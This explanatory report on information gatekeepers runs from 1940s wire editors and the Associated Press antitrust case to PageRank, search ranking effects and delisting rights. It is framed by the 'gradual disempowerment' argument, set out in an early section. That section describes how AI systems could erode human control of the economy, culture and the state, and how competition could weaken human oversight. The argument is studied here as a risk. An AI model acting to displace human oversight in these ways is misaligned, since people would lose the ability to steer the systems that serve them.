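# From editors to AI answers: information intermediaries and the gradual loss of human control

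## Gatekeepers, ranking systems and the idea of gradual disempowerment

An information intermediary is a person, organisation or system that stands between those who produce information and those who receive it, and affects what gets through. Newspaper editors who choose among news agency stories are intermediaries, and so are search engines, social media feeds and chatbots that answer questions from web pages their users never open. An intermediary that selects which items reach an audience is a gatekeeper. For most of the history of news, gatekeepers were people who made each choice themselves, but software now does much of this work. A ranking system scores every item and orders them by score, so most people see only the top items. A language model can replace the list with a single written reply.

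In 2025 a group of AI researchers argued that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small handovers to AI, without a machine revolt. They call this gradual disempowerment. News and search have gone through similar handovers for decades, so they are a natural place to look for the pattern.

Selection matters because people don't have enough attention to read everything. The economist Herbert Simon described this problem in a 1971 essay, excerpted at length in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015). Information consumes its recipients' attention, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", and somebody has to ration that attention. Simon added that recipients bear most of the cost of information, and he told friends to count their reading time when working out what the *New York Times* cost them. His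 rule for designers was that a new information system reduces the demands on everyone else's attention only if it absorbs more information than it produces.

A useful intermediary therefore has to discard most of the available material. Its power comes from this, because readers can't check what was discarded without using the attention that the intermediary was saving them.

### The wire editor and his wastebasket

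The word "gatekeeper" comes from research on family meals. The social psychologist Kurt Lewin's *Forces Behind Food Habits and Methods of Change* used interviews from 1942 with 107 housewives in a Midwestern town to study why people eat what they eat. Lewin reasoned that families eat most of what reaches the table, so he needed to explain how food gets there. It comes through channels such as the shop, the garden and home canning. Each channel has several steps, and at each step someone lets the food pass or stops it. In all five groups studied, wives controlled every channel except gardening. Nobody named children as controlling any channel, but children influenced the decisions indirectly by refusing food they were served.

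Lewin's last article applied the idea to news. He argued that either impartial rules or gatekeepers control a gate, and that the first task is to find out who the gatekeepers are. David Manning White, a journalism researcher who had known Lewin at the University of Iowa, took up that task. In *The "Gatekeeper"*, first published in 1950, White (1964) studied one wire editor, whom he called "Mr. Gates". The editor chose national and international stories for a morning paper with a circulation of about 30,000. In *The Roots of a Sociology of News*, Reese and Ballinger (2001) identify the paper as the *Peoria Star*.

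For a week in February 1949 Mr. Gates dropped every dispatch he rejected into a box beside his desk. At one in the morning, with his pages finished, he went through the box and wrote on each piece why he had turned it down, if he could remember. This took him up to two hours a night. Three agencies had sent him roughly 12,400 column inches of copy, of which he printed 1,297, about a tenth. White counted 1,333 reasons for rejection, which fall into these groups:

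| What Mr. Gates wrote on rejected copy | Times |
|---|---|
| No space, or too late to fit | 640 |
| Waiting for a later or fuller version | 172 |
| Not interesting | 104 |
| Dull or vague writing | 80 |
| Too far away or too regional | 76 |
| No good | 67 |
| Too much on the subject already | 62 |
| Trivial | 55 |
| "Never use this", "propaganda", poor taste and similar objections | 55 |
| Another agency's version preferred, and two oddments | 22 |

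White concluded that news selection was "highly subjective". According to the notes, Mr. Gates rejected one story because its subject was "too Red". He also admitted disliking "Truman's economics, daylight saving time and warm beer", and giving little help to a "publicity-seeking minority with headquarters in Rome".

The counts support a more ordinary explanation. Nearly half the reasons concern space or time, and about 4% are openly opinionated. An editor can still write "no space" on a story he also dislikes, as Mr. Gates did when he marked one agency's version of a cardinal's complaint about press coverage of a trial "No space—pure propaganda". But White also noticed that the share of "no space" notes rose as the evening went on and the pages filled, as one would expect if most of them were true.

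Reese and Ballinger object on different grounds. They argue that White attributed too much power to a man who mainly chose among near-identical stories from rival agencies. Whitney and Becker (1982), in *'Keeping the Gates' for Gatekeepers*, report a reanalysis of White's data that supports this argument. Seven kinds of news were ranked by how much the agencies sent and again by how much Mr. Gates used. The two rankings correlated at 0.64, where 1 would mean an identical order. When another researcher went back to the same editor in 1966, the correlation was 0.80.

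A correlation like that could mean that agency editors and newspaper editors share a sense of what counts as news. Whitney and Becker ran an experiment to separate the two explanations. They gave 46 newspaper and television editors in Ohio two stacks of 98 story openings and asked them to choose 21 from each. One stack copied the usual agency mix, while the other held equal numbers of all seven kinds of story. Politics made up 21.4% of the usual mix and 21.7% of the editors' choices from it, but 14.3% of the even stack and 9.7% of their choices from that. Across the seven kinds, the editors' choices from one stack were almost unrelated to their choices from the other, so a shared sense of news explains little. Editors did not follow the usual mix for international stories, choosing a far smaller share than it offered. Seven categories are also few for a correlation, and choosing from story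 openings differs from filling a page on deadline. Still, the result fits the view that whoever sets the mix of stories editors receive does much of the selecting.

### Sixteen desks in Wisconsin

Mr. Gates could compare three agencies, which most small papers could not do. In *Across the Desk* (1956), Walter Gieber studied the wire desks of 16 Wisconsin afternoon dailies that subscribed only to the Associated Press (AP), the news agency that American newspapers own jointly. Gieber interviewed each editor, watched him work, had him mark up a mock file of stories, collected a day's rejected copy and measured how much of the wire reached print. The papers used 51% of the items AP sent, with a range from 36.7% to 69.4%.

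Gieber found the typical editor in a "strait jacket of mechanical details". For ten of the 16, the composing room controlled the flow of copy. Most "butchered" stories from the bottom up to make them fit. The editors had many opinions about the news and called much of it junk, but this generally didn't affect what they ran. They followed AP's list of the day's main stories, which it called the budget. Gieber judged that this made AP the real selector and the editor a secondary one. He wrote that "the automaton has not yet taken over the wire desk", but he thought selection was already mechanical.

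Readers barely figured in it. Two editors said they could only guess who their readers were, and a third said, "I don't give a damn for the public."

Gieber thought pressure from publishers and other superiors was generally unimportant, but he recorded exceptions. One editor rejected stories about Democrats because of his paper's politics. Six others used layout to favour Republicans, and seven said their superiors' worry about local businessmen led them to drop or play down gloomy economic news. A 1955 study by the sociologist Warren Breed, which Reese and Ballinger set beside White's, suggests how both findings could be true. Breed interviewed 120 newsmen and found that publishers rarely had to issue orders. Reporters learned the paper's policy from what their editors crossed out and from the occasional reprimand, until they no longer needed telling. An editor who has absorbed a policy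 this way may well report no pressure.

The Commission on Freedom of the Press, a panel of American scholars led by Robert Hutchins, had made the point about owners more bluntly a few years earlier. According to the summary in Nieman Reports' *1947* (1947), the commission held that owners determine "which facts, which versions of the facts, and which ideas" reach the public. Three press services supplied the papers that accounted for 99.8% of all daily circulation.

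Before automation, at least in the American press around 1950, agency editors and publishers controlled the selection of news, with some discretion left to the person at the desk. The public did not have that control, so when software later replaces editors as the gatekeeper, it takes separate evidence to show that the public lost anything. The automation of selection, the concentration of ownership and the public's loss of influence are distinct developments. The newspapers that Gieber and the commission described had concentrated ownership and readers with little say, but no automated selection.

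### Gradual disempowerment

The fear of losing influence by degrees has its fullest statement in Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Most writing on catastrophic AI risk imagines either deliberate misuse or a sudden bid for power by a machine with the wrong goals. Kulveit and colleagues need neither. Their argument rests on six claims:

1. Large social systems such as markets and governments broadly serve people today, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
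2. Two things keep them serving people: deliberate human action, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely on people less, both of these weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can worsen the others. Economic power, for example, can buy favourable regulation.
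6. If the drift goes far enough across all of them, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps not even enough to survive.

In *Position*, a version from July 2025, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) restate the fourth claim to say that AI may amplify existing mismatches with human preferences.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim, which covers explicit control and implicit alignment. Explicit control is the deliberate steering of a system by voting, buying, striking, regulating or editing. Implicit alignment is the tendency of a system to serve people because it cannot run without their work, attention or consent. A shop sells coffee to people because they have money, and they have money mostly because someone needs their labour. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues note that a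 government that lives off oil revenue and needs its citizens less tends to answer to them less. Culture depends on people too, because ideas have always needed human minds to carry them, so an idea that ruined its carriers tended to disappear with them. On this account, people underrate implicit alignment because they have never seen a society without it.

Disempowerment could be relative or, more severely, absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may be comfortable, even richer than before, while their share of the decisions shrinks. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to draft and interpret laws. In absolute disempowerment, people live under rules they cannot understand, or struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

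Intermediaries appear in the argument's account of culture. In the milder version, people would meet culture "through AI intermediaries that curate, interpret, and personalize content" and would rely on AI for news and analysis. AI systems would also make most of the content, at first still for human audiences. Human creators would survive in niches or as directors of machine work, and some would start writing for AI readers, much as creators already cater to recommendation algorithms' quirks. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people would be far less able to steer where culture goes next, though they don't call this outcome bad in itself. They add that opting out might become impractical, because parts of culture could require an AI go-between as a court case requires a lawyer.

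Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone intending it. A firm that insists on human oversight loses business to one that doesn't, and states face the same pressure from rival states. Remedies can also backfire. If a government taxes AI profits and hands the money out, citizens gain an income but now rely on a state that no longer needs them.

### Four questions for any intermediary

These are claims about whole civilisations, and a wire desk or a news feed is a small piece of one. Four questions bring them down to the scale of a single intermediary:

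- Who selects?
- By what rule?
- Which human contributions does the selection depend on?
- Who can inspect it, contest it or leave?

Control over selection often lies with someone other than the person choosing the stories. Gieber had to look past 16 editors to AP to find it, and with software we have to look past the system in a similar way. Voinea (2025), in *Reconceptualizing Gatekeeping in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the theory, argues that power over selection moves to whoever sets a system's objectives, which then serve as the selection rule. A feed designed for engagement will favour whatever grabs attention, while one designed for diversity could bring up stories that few people have seen. A written objective is in one way easier to examine than Mr. Gates's judgement. He rejected hundreds of stories for lack of room, but when White later asked about his tests,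 he named clarity, conciseness and angle, not space.

The question about human contributions is meant to identify implicit alignment, where a system's dependence on people gives them some influence over it. Newspaper owners needed reporters, which gave reporters some room to resist. Breed recalled that he and his colleagues at a Hearst paper in Oakland mocked the owner's patriotic line by exaggerating it, writing that speakers "proclaimed" things rather than said them. Machines can also depend on people. PageRank, Google's early method of scoring web pages, used links that people had chosen to make. The children Lewin described had this kind of leverage over the family's dinner, though they controlled no channel.

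Newspaper readers in the 1940s had little ability to inspect, contest or leave, which are all forms of explicit control. White learned why Mr. Gates, an editor, rejected stories only because Mr. Gates agreed to keep the evidence. The Hutchins Commission complained that an unwritten rule stopped newspapers from criticising one another, and proposed an independent agency to report on the press every year. A dissatisfied reader could cancel a subscription, but only one in twelve cities with a daily paper had competing dailies. In about a hundred places, the owner of the only newspaper also owned the only radio station.

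## The Associated Press and the telegraph, 1846–1945

Gieber found that the Associated Press did much of the news selection for the editors he studied. The AP began as a way for newspapers to share telegraph bills. Publishers owned it, and people did all its work. Within a century it was the largest source of news in the United States, and its members could stop competing papers from getting its stories.

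### Sharing the cost of the wire

In 1844 Samuel Morse failed to sell his telegraph patent to Congress, according to the American Historical Association's *Historical Perspectives on Federal Regulation of the Media* (2024). Private companies therefore built the American network, and newspapers had to pay their rates. New York publishers founded the AP in 1846. A dispatch costs about the same to gather whether one paper prints it or a hundred, so papers that shared the cost could each print far more news. In *Associated Press et al. v. United States* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court cited a finding that no newspaper could afford to collect the world's news alone.

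*Network Competition and Exclusive Contracts* (Le, 2024) reconstructs how AP members shared costs and news in the early 20th century. AP leased circuits from telegraph companies. Each member paid for its own connection, split the cost of its circuit with the other papers on it, and contributed to general expenses in proportion to the local population. Le's analysis of AP's bills for 1926 implies that doubling the number of papers around a news bureau lowered each paper's bill by about a sixth. Members also supplied their local news to the rest, so a larger network carried more news. A new agency therefore had to compete with a service that was cheaper and had wider coverage.

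Telegraph companies also needed the newspapers. *A Very Fierce War*, a history of the lines between New York and Halifax, quotes Daniel Craig, later AP's general agent, as saying that investors would not have built the Nova Scotia lines without the press's business. The history also reprints a Boston newspaper's 1850 complaint about F.O.J. Smith, who controlled the wires from Boston to Portland. The newspaper accused Smith of trying to put his own men in the Halifax news office so that he could use coded messages to speculate on news before anyone else had it.

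By 1866 Western Union had bought out its main rivals. Blondheim (2004), in *Rehearsal for Media Regulation*, puts its share of the telegraph business above 90%. Western Union carried AP's news on favourable terms, and AP's papers gave it their business and withheld support from competing telegraph companies. This protected both from competition, because a new news agency needed wires and a new telegraph company needed newspapers. Contemporaries called the pair "a double-headed monopoly". Western Union was a household name, but Blondheim points out that few Americans had heard of AP, although nearly everyone who could read saw its dispatches daily.

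Some publishers objected. Joseph Medill of the *Chicago Tribune* called the New York association "a monopoly in the worst sense of the word" (Blanchard, 1987, *The Associated Press Antitrust Suit*). His grandson, Robert McCormick, later ran the *Tribune* and fought in court for AP's right to exclude newspapers.

### The election of 1876

The most serious accusation against Western Union and AP is that they helped the Republican Rutherford Hayes win the presidency in the 1876 election, after early returns had favoured the Democrat, Samuel Tilden. According to a passage reproduced on the quotation website WordHelp, both companies wanted Hayes in office, and AP's main political operator, William Henry Smith, was a close friend of Hayes. Lasar (2011) calls Western Union "militantly pro-Republican".

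The role of John Reid, the managing editor of the *New York Times*, is better documented. Reid was a fierce Republican and refused to believe that Hayes had lost. Hoogenboom's *Disputed Election* recounts that he hurried to party headquarters shortly after six in the morning and said that AP dispatches gave Hayes both Florida and Oregon. Reid then pressed the party's chairman to tell Republicans in the disputed states not to concede. According to The Reconstruction Era's *Counting the Vote in 1876*, he took the telegrams to Western Union himself and charged them to the *Times*.

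This shows a partisan editor making quick use of the telegraph, but not that Western Union gave Republicans anything it refused to Democrats, since Reid paid to send his messages. AP's reports may also have been wrong without being slanted. Hoogenboom thinks the encouraging news from the disputed states probably originated in telegrams that another Republican, Daniel Sickles, had sent there during the night.

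A later leak is more awkward for Western Union because its customers evidently couldn't count on their messages staying private. A few years after the election, telegrams from the company's files reached the press and revealed that Democrats, Tilden's party, had tried to bribe the state boards that certified the vote, according to American Heritage. In 1878 a committee set up by House Democrats found nothing of substance against Hayes and cast more doubt on Tilden, the magazine reports. That inquiry concerned the candidates' conduct, so it doesn't clear AP.

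The companies probably had the means and perhaps the motive to favour Hayes, but the evidence that they slanted the news or the service is thin. The suspicion was still plausible. *Poisoned at the Source* (2011), which draws on company and government records, found that AP and its European partners relied on subsidies, information and telegraph facilities from the firms and governments they reported on.

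### Keeping the wire from local rivals

In the 1890s, when AP was an Illinois corporation, its membership rules let a member veto any applicant that would compete with that member. AP also suspended the *Inter-Ocean*, a Chicago paper, for buying news from a second agency. The Illinois Supreme Court sided with the paper in 1900 and warned that the rules would let AP "dictate the character of news". AP's publishers responded by setting up a new corporation in New York.

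The new by-laws replaced the veto with a "right of protest", which the other members could override only by a four-fifths vote. Blanchard's figures come from the later trial record. Of 603 original members, 278 received protest rights, and more than a hundred of these rights extended 60 miles from the city of publication. Between 1900 and 1928, a hundred applicants faced a protest right and six were admitted, none of them in the protesting paper's own city. All four who tried between 1929 and 1941 failed. Around 1930, AP narrowed the right to cover only papers published in the same city at the same time of day, but extended it to everyone who had been a member for five years.

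AP also won a form of property right in news in 1918, when the Supreme Court ruled against the International News Service. This rival agency had bribed people at AP papers for early copies of stories and had copied others from bulletin boards and first editions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Collaboration and Competition in Information and News During Antitrust's Formative Era* contrasts the majority's view with that of Justice Louis Brandeis, who argued that anyone could use facts once they were published. Brandeis suggested that an agency might earn protection by supplying its news to every paper that applied, at reasonable rates, but AP got the protection without that duty.

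### Common carriage and rival agencies

Congress had tried to break the telegraph monopoly as early as 1866. The Telegraph Act of that year let any company chartered in any state build lines across the country and outlawed some of the contracts that kept rivals off the land they needed. Wolff's *The Telegraph Act of 1866* calls the act's aims limited, but Honsowetz's *Impact of Federal Preemption on Competition in the United States Telegraph Market* finds that rivals used it to enter the market.

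In 1910 the Mann–Elkins Act made interstate telegraph companies common carriers, a legal class that already included railways. They had to serve all customers on reasonable terms and could not give any of them an undue advantage, although the Act allowed a separate rate for press messages. The Center for Journalism & Liberty's *Financing Free Speech* (2020), an advocacy paper, counts equal access to the telegraph among the achievements of 20th-century policy. But these duties applied only to telegraph service, so a paper that AP had turned away could send telegrams but still had no right to AP's dispatches.

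Competition did more for excluded papers, and it started before the Act. The publisher E.W. Scripps founded the United Press (UP) in 1907, so that anyone could start a newspaper in any American city despite AP. William Randolph Hearst's INS followed. The judge Learned Hand (1943), in *United States v. Associated Press*, compared the three agencies as they stood in the early 1940s:

| | AP | UP | INS |
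|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending | about $12 million | nearly $7 million | $2.6 million |
| Customers | 1,274 member newspapers | 981 domestic subscribers | 592 subscribers, 338 of them newspapers |
| Staff | 5,394 | 2,885 | over 2,100, including freelances |
| Bureaus in the United States | 94 | 61 | 32 |

UP grew partly because of the rules that Scripps opposed, since papers shut out of AP had to buy their news elsewhere. Using a model of the market, Le estimates that without AP's exclusive territories, UP would have had 30% fewer newspapers in 1920 and 40% fewer in 1924, and would probably have closed. The model makes simplifying assumptions, such as that every AP member had a local monopoly on the service, which was true in practice but not always formally. In the model, UP's arrival greatly reduced the harm to readers, but they were still worse off than if any paper could have joined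 AP.

UP didn't live up to Scripps's promise of openness either. Le finds that fewer than 2% of UP's markets had more than one UP paper. By the 1940s, 215 UP subscribers had contracts under which a local competitor would have to pay them a fixed sum before it could take the service. In 26 cities the established papers had AP membership and such contracts with both UP and INS, so a newcomer would have to make a substantial payment whichever agency it chose.

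### *Associated Press v. United States*

Marshall Field III, heir to a department-store fortune, launched the *Chicago Sun* in late 1941 as a liberal morning paper to compete with McCormick's conservative *Tribune*. The *Tribune* held the protest right. Field offered Hearst $250,000 for an unused morning membership in Chicago, but Hearst refused. When other AP members urged McCormick to waive his right, he offered to do so if they all waived theirs, and they dropped the subject. He also applied for AP membership for an afternoon paper he had no plans to publish. He later admitted that this gave other Chicago members a reason to defend their own protest rights.

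In April 1942, with the Justice Department already investigating, AP's members lowered the vote needed to admit a competitor from four-fifths to a simple majority, then voted to keep the *Sun* out. Hand explained that the lower threshold made little difference because, although few members competed with any given applicant, each knew he might one day face a rival of his own and would want the others' votes against it.

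The government sued that August. The by-laws at issue worked together:

- AP could supply its news only to members.
- Members had to give AP the spontaneous news of their districts, meaning events they hadn't uncovered by their own enterprise, and could give it to no other agency or publisher.
- An applicant with a competitor inside AP needed that competitor's consent or a majority vote. Without a waiver it also had to pay 10% of everything AP had collected from members in the same market since 1900.
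- It had to give up any exclusive rights to other news services, and obtain those services for its competitors on request.

The Supreme Court put the fee for a Chicago morning paper at about $417,000. According to Blanchard, a change to the formula in 1943 had reduced it to about $334,000. An applicant that would not compete with an AP member paid nothing.

Hand's court ruled against AP in 1943. AP had argued that nobody needed its service, and sales figures gave the claim some support. The *Sun* was selling 327,000 copies without AP by July 1942, and the *New York Daily News* had reached 1.2 million before it joined. Hand answered that no two agencies' reports are interchangeable, because people make choices at every stage, from the reporter's first version to the headline. Readers therefore miss something when their paper loses a major service. He wrote that the First Amendment rests on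 the assumption that sound conclusions come from "a multitude of tongues" more often than from authoritative selection. The near-identical stories Mr. Gates received from three agencies suggest that Hand overestimated how much agencies' reports differed.

The Supreme Court upheld the ruling by five votes to three in June 1945. Justice Hugo Black's opinion relied on ordinary antitrust law. It held that the by-laws restrained trade on their face, so the government didn't have to prove that AP was a monopoly or that its news was indispensable. Black also rejected AP's argument that readers could get its news by buying the member paper in their city.

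AP claimed that the case violated the freedom of the press. Black replied that the First Amendment protects the public's access to "diverse and antagonistic sources", and that its ban on government censorship doesn't allow private groups to censor one another. "Freedom to publish means freedom for all and not for some," he wrote. The order didn't force AP to print anything, and the only requirement to print that Black found in the record was AP's own rule that members must publish some of its news.

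Justice Felix Frankfurter agreed with the result but wanted to rest it on the public's special interest in news, since truth and understanding "are not wares like peanuts or potatoes". Black had compared the restraints to those in the tile, lumber and women's clothing trades. Black's narrower ground made the case easier to win, but it protected competition between publishers and gave readers no separate claim.

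In dissent, Justice Owen Roberts described AP as a cooperative keeping for its members what they had paid to produce, and feared that the ruling would be a first step towards state control of the press. The suit's origins gave this fear some basis. Field had given money to President Roosevelt's 1940 campaign, and Roosevelt personally approved the suit against a group that included one of his harshest critics. But the order itself gave the government little power to abuse. AP could still restrict its membership, provided that members who competed with an applicant had no power over the application and that AP did not consider how admitting the applicant would affect them. Unlike the later Fairness Doctrine for broadcasters, the order did not require anyone to cover particular views.

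### Who gained from the ruling

AP's members adopted new by-laws in November 1945 and admitted Field as an associate member, a class that had no vote under the earlier rules. The following January the trial judges, Hand, Swan and Hand (1946), suspended part of their injunction while those by-laws stayed in force. McCormick's allies in Congress tried to exempt news cooperatives from antitrust law, but the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee refused to bring their bill to a vote in 1947. This was a full reversal, because competing papers regained access that AP's members had denied them for decades, and the members failed to take it back.

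AP lost little from the suit, and Blanchard concludes that it came out stronger than before. One possible reason, based on Le's model, is that the excluded papers had been UP's natural customers and could now apply to join AP. UP was by then far too large to collapse in the way the model predicts for its early years, but it merged with INS in 1958, leaving two major agencies instead of three.

The AP editors who selected the news answered to a small group of publishers. Members got an extra vote for every $25 of AP bonds they held, up to 40 votes, and by Hand's count 99 newspapers had nearly 80% of the voting power. The court order changed neither this arrangement nor the editors' control over news selection. The government could attack AP's precise rules for admitting newspapers, but the editors' news judgement followed no written rule that a court could strike out.

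AP depended on people to gather its news throughout this period. More than 100,000 people collected news that reached it, and its members' papers supplied much of the local material. According to the theory of implicit alignment, this dependence should have given them influence. But a member that broke the rules by sharing its news elsewhere could be fined $1,000, suspended or expelled, with no right of appeal, and AP was steadily replacing members' reports with those of its own staff. Although AP needed its contributors as a group, it could do without almost any one of them. This kind of dependence gives people leverage only if they can withhold their work together or take it elsewhere.

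After the 1945 ruling, a rejected newspaper could contest its exclusion from AP, and a member could leave for UP. Readers, however, could not inspect what AP discarded or vote on who ran it. The ruling made it easier for a second paper to exist, but most cities with a daily still had no competing one, and in many of them AP's news reached readers through a single editor.

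## Google Search and the end of human-made web directories

Like newspapers, the first popular guides to the World Wide Web had human gatekeepers. In January 1994 two Stanford students, Jerry Yang and David Filo, started a list of links called "Jerry and David's Guide to the World Wide Web". It grew into the Yahoo Directory, whose editors sorted websites into a tree of categories seven or more levels deep. Someone who wanted a chess site clicked on recreation, then games, then board games, then chess. In October 2002 Yahoo replaced these listings in its main results with pages that software had collected. Google had used software to collect pages from the start, and by 2009 it received 80% of American searches.

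### Sorting the web by hand

Two engineers at Sun Microsystems launched a volunteer-run rival to Yahoo in June 1998. Netscape, a browser company, bought it that October and renamed it the Open Directory Project. At the time, it listed about 100,000 sites and had about 4,500 editors. Five years later it listed four million sites, and AOL, Netscape and Google offered versions of it to their users.

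Each new volunteer applied to edit one small category, and the project turned most applicants down. Site owners complained for years that editors favoured their own sites and kept competitors out. From 2003 anyone could report abuse through a public form, but senior editors used a private forum to discuss removing a colleague and did not tell the colleague.

The editors could not keep up with the web. An unofficial estimate put the directory at 1.6 million listings in April 2000, and two months later Google announced an index of about a billion pages. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because a directory usually lists a site once while a search engine records each of its pages. But the listings also needed upkeep, since sites move, close and change hands. The directory had about 7,330 active editors in August 2006. If it still listed four million sites, that was an average of more than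 500 per editor. A program called Robozilla found dead links, but a person still had to deal with each one. Yahoo offered a faster review for $299, which companies could afford more easily than hobbyists.

Categories were also a poor fit for many questions. An editor had to decide in advance where a site belonged, while a search engine could look for any combination of words. Readers moved to search long before the directories closed. Google dropped its copy of the Open Directory in 2011, Yahoo closed its directory in 2014, and AOL, which had bought Netscape, shut down the Open Directory in March 2017.

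### How PageRank works

Sergey Brin and Larry Page, then doctoral students at Stanford, described Google's alternative in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998). People usually link to a page because they have judged it worth visiting. PageRank treats these links as votes and gives more weight to votes from pages that have received many votes.

Brin and Page imagined a "random surfer" who keeps clicking on links at random but sometimes gets bored and jumps to a random page. A page's PageRank is the share of time the surfer spends there in the long run. The probability that the surfer follows a link, rather than jumping, is the damping factor *d*, usually 0.85. For a page *p* on a web of *N* pages, the formula is:

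PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × [PR(q₁)/L(q₁) + PR(q₂)/L(q₂) + …]

Here q₁, q₂ and so on are the pages that link to *p*, and L(q) is the number of links on page *q*. The first term accounts for the random jumps. In the second term, each linking page divides its score equally among the pages it links to. Brin and Page wrote the first term as 1 − d, which multiplies all the scores by *N* without changing their order.

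Suppose the web has three pages. A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. With *d* at 0.85, the first term is 0.15/3, or 0.05, so:

- A = 0.05 + 0.85 × C
- B = 0.05 + 0.85 × A/2
- C = 0.05 + 0.85 × (A/2 + B)

Each score depends on the others. A computer therefore starts with equal scores, puts them into the right-hand sides to get new ones, and repeats this until the numbers stop changing:

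| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.192 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.454 | 0.192 | 0.355 |
| 3 | 0.351 | 0.243 | 0.406 |
| Final | 0.388 | 0.215 | 0.397 |

C ranks first because two pages link to it. A and B have one incoming link each, but A scores far higher because it gets C's whole vote, while B shares A's vote with C.

PageRank doesn't depend on what the user is looking for, so Google combined it with other evidence, such as the words on a page and the wording of links to it. The method needed no editors, but it relied on millions of people making links for their own reasons. Google's success made links less reliable as evidence, because people began to buy them and to build networks of sites that linked to one another to raise their rank. A listing in the Open Directory also helped a site's rank, so speculators took over lapsed web addresses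 that the directory still listed.

### Clicks, raters and machine-learned ranking

Much of what outsiders know about Google's later ranking comes from *United States v. Google*, an antitrust case that went to trial in 2023. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) argues one side of the case, but it quotes the trial court's findings at length. The court found that user data "directly improves quality" at every stage of search. Google records which results people click, how long they spend on the results page and whether they come back after following a link. It uses these records to decide which pages to collect, interpret misspelled queries and rank results. In an internal presentation that became a trial exhibit, a Google engineer explained that the company hardly looked at documents themselves, but at how people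 reacted to them.

Search Engine Roundtable, a trade publication, collected further details from the court's 2025 ruling on remedies. A log called Glue stores each query and the user's language, location and device, along with the results shown and what the user did with them. A machine-learned model called RankEmbed BERT helps rank results. Google trained it on 70 days of search logs and on scores from human quality raters, who are paid to judge results. PageRank is still one component of a page's quality score, but most of that score now comes from the page itself.

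So the ranking rule still depended on human choices, increasingly those of searchers as well as people who made links. This dependence helps keep search useful, since a result that searchers keep abandoning is likely to drop in the rankings. But searchers have even less leverage over Google than local contributors had over AP, because few searchers know that their clicks train a ranking system.

The dependence on user data has mostly helped Google, which already had the most users. Google trained one ranking signal on 13 months of user data, and the court found that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, would need more than 17 years to collect as much.

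### The power of position

Clicks are an imperfect measure of quality because people tend to click the top results. When the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service, it reported that the ten results on the first page generally get about 95% of clicks, while the first result on the second page gets about 1%.

People may click the top results because those results are better, so researchers have tested the effect of position by changing the order. In *In Google We Trust* (2007), Pan and colleagues tracked students' eye movements while they used Google and secretly rearranged some of the results. The students still preferred links near the top, even when their descriptions were less relevant. They looked more carefully when the ranking was poor, but found the right answer less often. The Commission cited evidence that moving the first result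 to third place cuts its clicks by about half.

*An engine not a camera* (2024) tested how the order of results affects clicks during people's ordinary searches. Its browser extension, Powermeter, rearranged results on Google and Bing as if the search engine had updated its algorithm, and recorded the clicks. Swapping the first and third results had a significant effect on what people clicked. Because the extension moved pages without altering their content, the difference in clicks measures the search engine's own influence over traffic.

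Rankings can influence what people click on more than what they choose. A 2018 study by the economist Raluca Ursu used data from an experiment in which Expedia had shown hotels in random order. A hotel's position affected whether people clicked on it, but not whether they booked it once they had clicked.

*The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) used five randomised experiments with 4,556 undecided voters to test whether search rankings could affect votes. Participants read short descriptions of the candidates and gave their preferences, then had up to 15 minutes to research the election on a mock search engine. Everyone had access to the same 30 results, which linked to real web pages. One group saw pages favouring one candidate first, another saw the reverse order, and a control group saw a mixed order.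 Everyone then gave their preferences again.

Epstein and Robertson measured how much support for the favoured candidate grew in the groups that saw biased rankings:

| Participants | Election | Increase in support |
|---|---|---|
| 306 people in San Diego, in three experiments | Australia, 2010 | 37% to 63% |
| 2,100 Americans online | Australia, 2010 | 37% |
| 2,150 Indian voters online | India, 2014, during the campaign | 11% |

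These are relative increases. If 50 out of 100 people supported a candidate before searching, a 37% rise would bring the number to about 69, and an 11% rise to between 55 and 56. Most participants didn't notice the bias, and putting one page that favoured the other candidate near the top made it even harder to spot.

The largest effects came from Americans judging Australian politicians they knew almost nothing about. The Indian participants were choosing in their own election and had heard about it from other sources, so their much smaller shift is a better guide to real campaigns. Even that shift may be too high, because the participants searched once, saw a heavily slanted ranking and answered immediately afterwards, but voters in a real campaign might see a slanted ranking many times. The experiments don't show that any search engine has slanted its rankings this way. Amit Singhal, then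 Google's head of search, replied in 2015 that Google had never re-ranked results to manipulate opinion.

A ranking could still favour a candidate without anyone intending it, if that candidate's supporters make more links or click more. In a 2017 follow-up study, Epstein, Robertson and two colleagues found that warnings about biased results reduced the effect. Only alternating between results that favoured one candidate and results that favoured the other removed the effect entirely.

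### The right to delisting

Europe's highest court gave individuals some control over search results in 2014. Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard, had complained that a Google search for his name led to newspaper notices from 1998 about the auction of his property to pay social security debts. The court held that Google was responsible for how it processed personal data. If a person asked, Google had to remove links from the results of searches for their name when the information was inadequate, irrelevant, no longer relevant or excessive, unless the public's interest in finding it was greater. The newspaper could keep the notices online, and other searches could still lead to them. In 2019 the court ruled that European law did not require Google to remove links worldwide.

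Over five years, people used this right to ask Google to delist 3.2 million web addresses, and Google delisted a little under half of them, according to *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* by Bertram and colleagues (2019), most of them Google employees. Just a thousand requesters, including law firms and reputation management companies, made 16% of the requests.

By this report's definition, the right to be forgotten is a reversal, though a narrow one. People regained some control over what a search for their own name turns up, and they can appeal to a regulator or a court if Google refuses a request. But Google makes the first decision, so the law gave it a new editorial task. When the person named gains control, people searching the name lose access to some links and can't see which ones are missing. The right gives neither of them a say in how Google ranks everything else.

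### Defaults and *United States v. Google*

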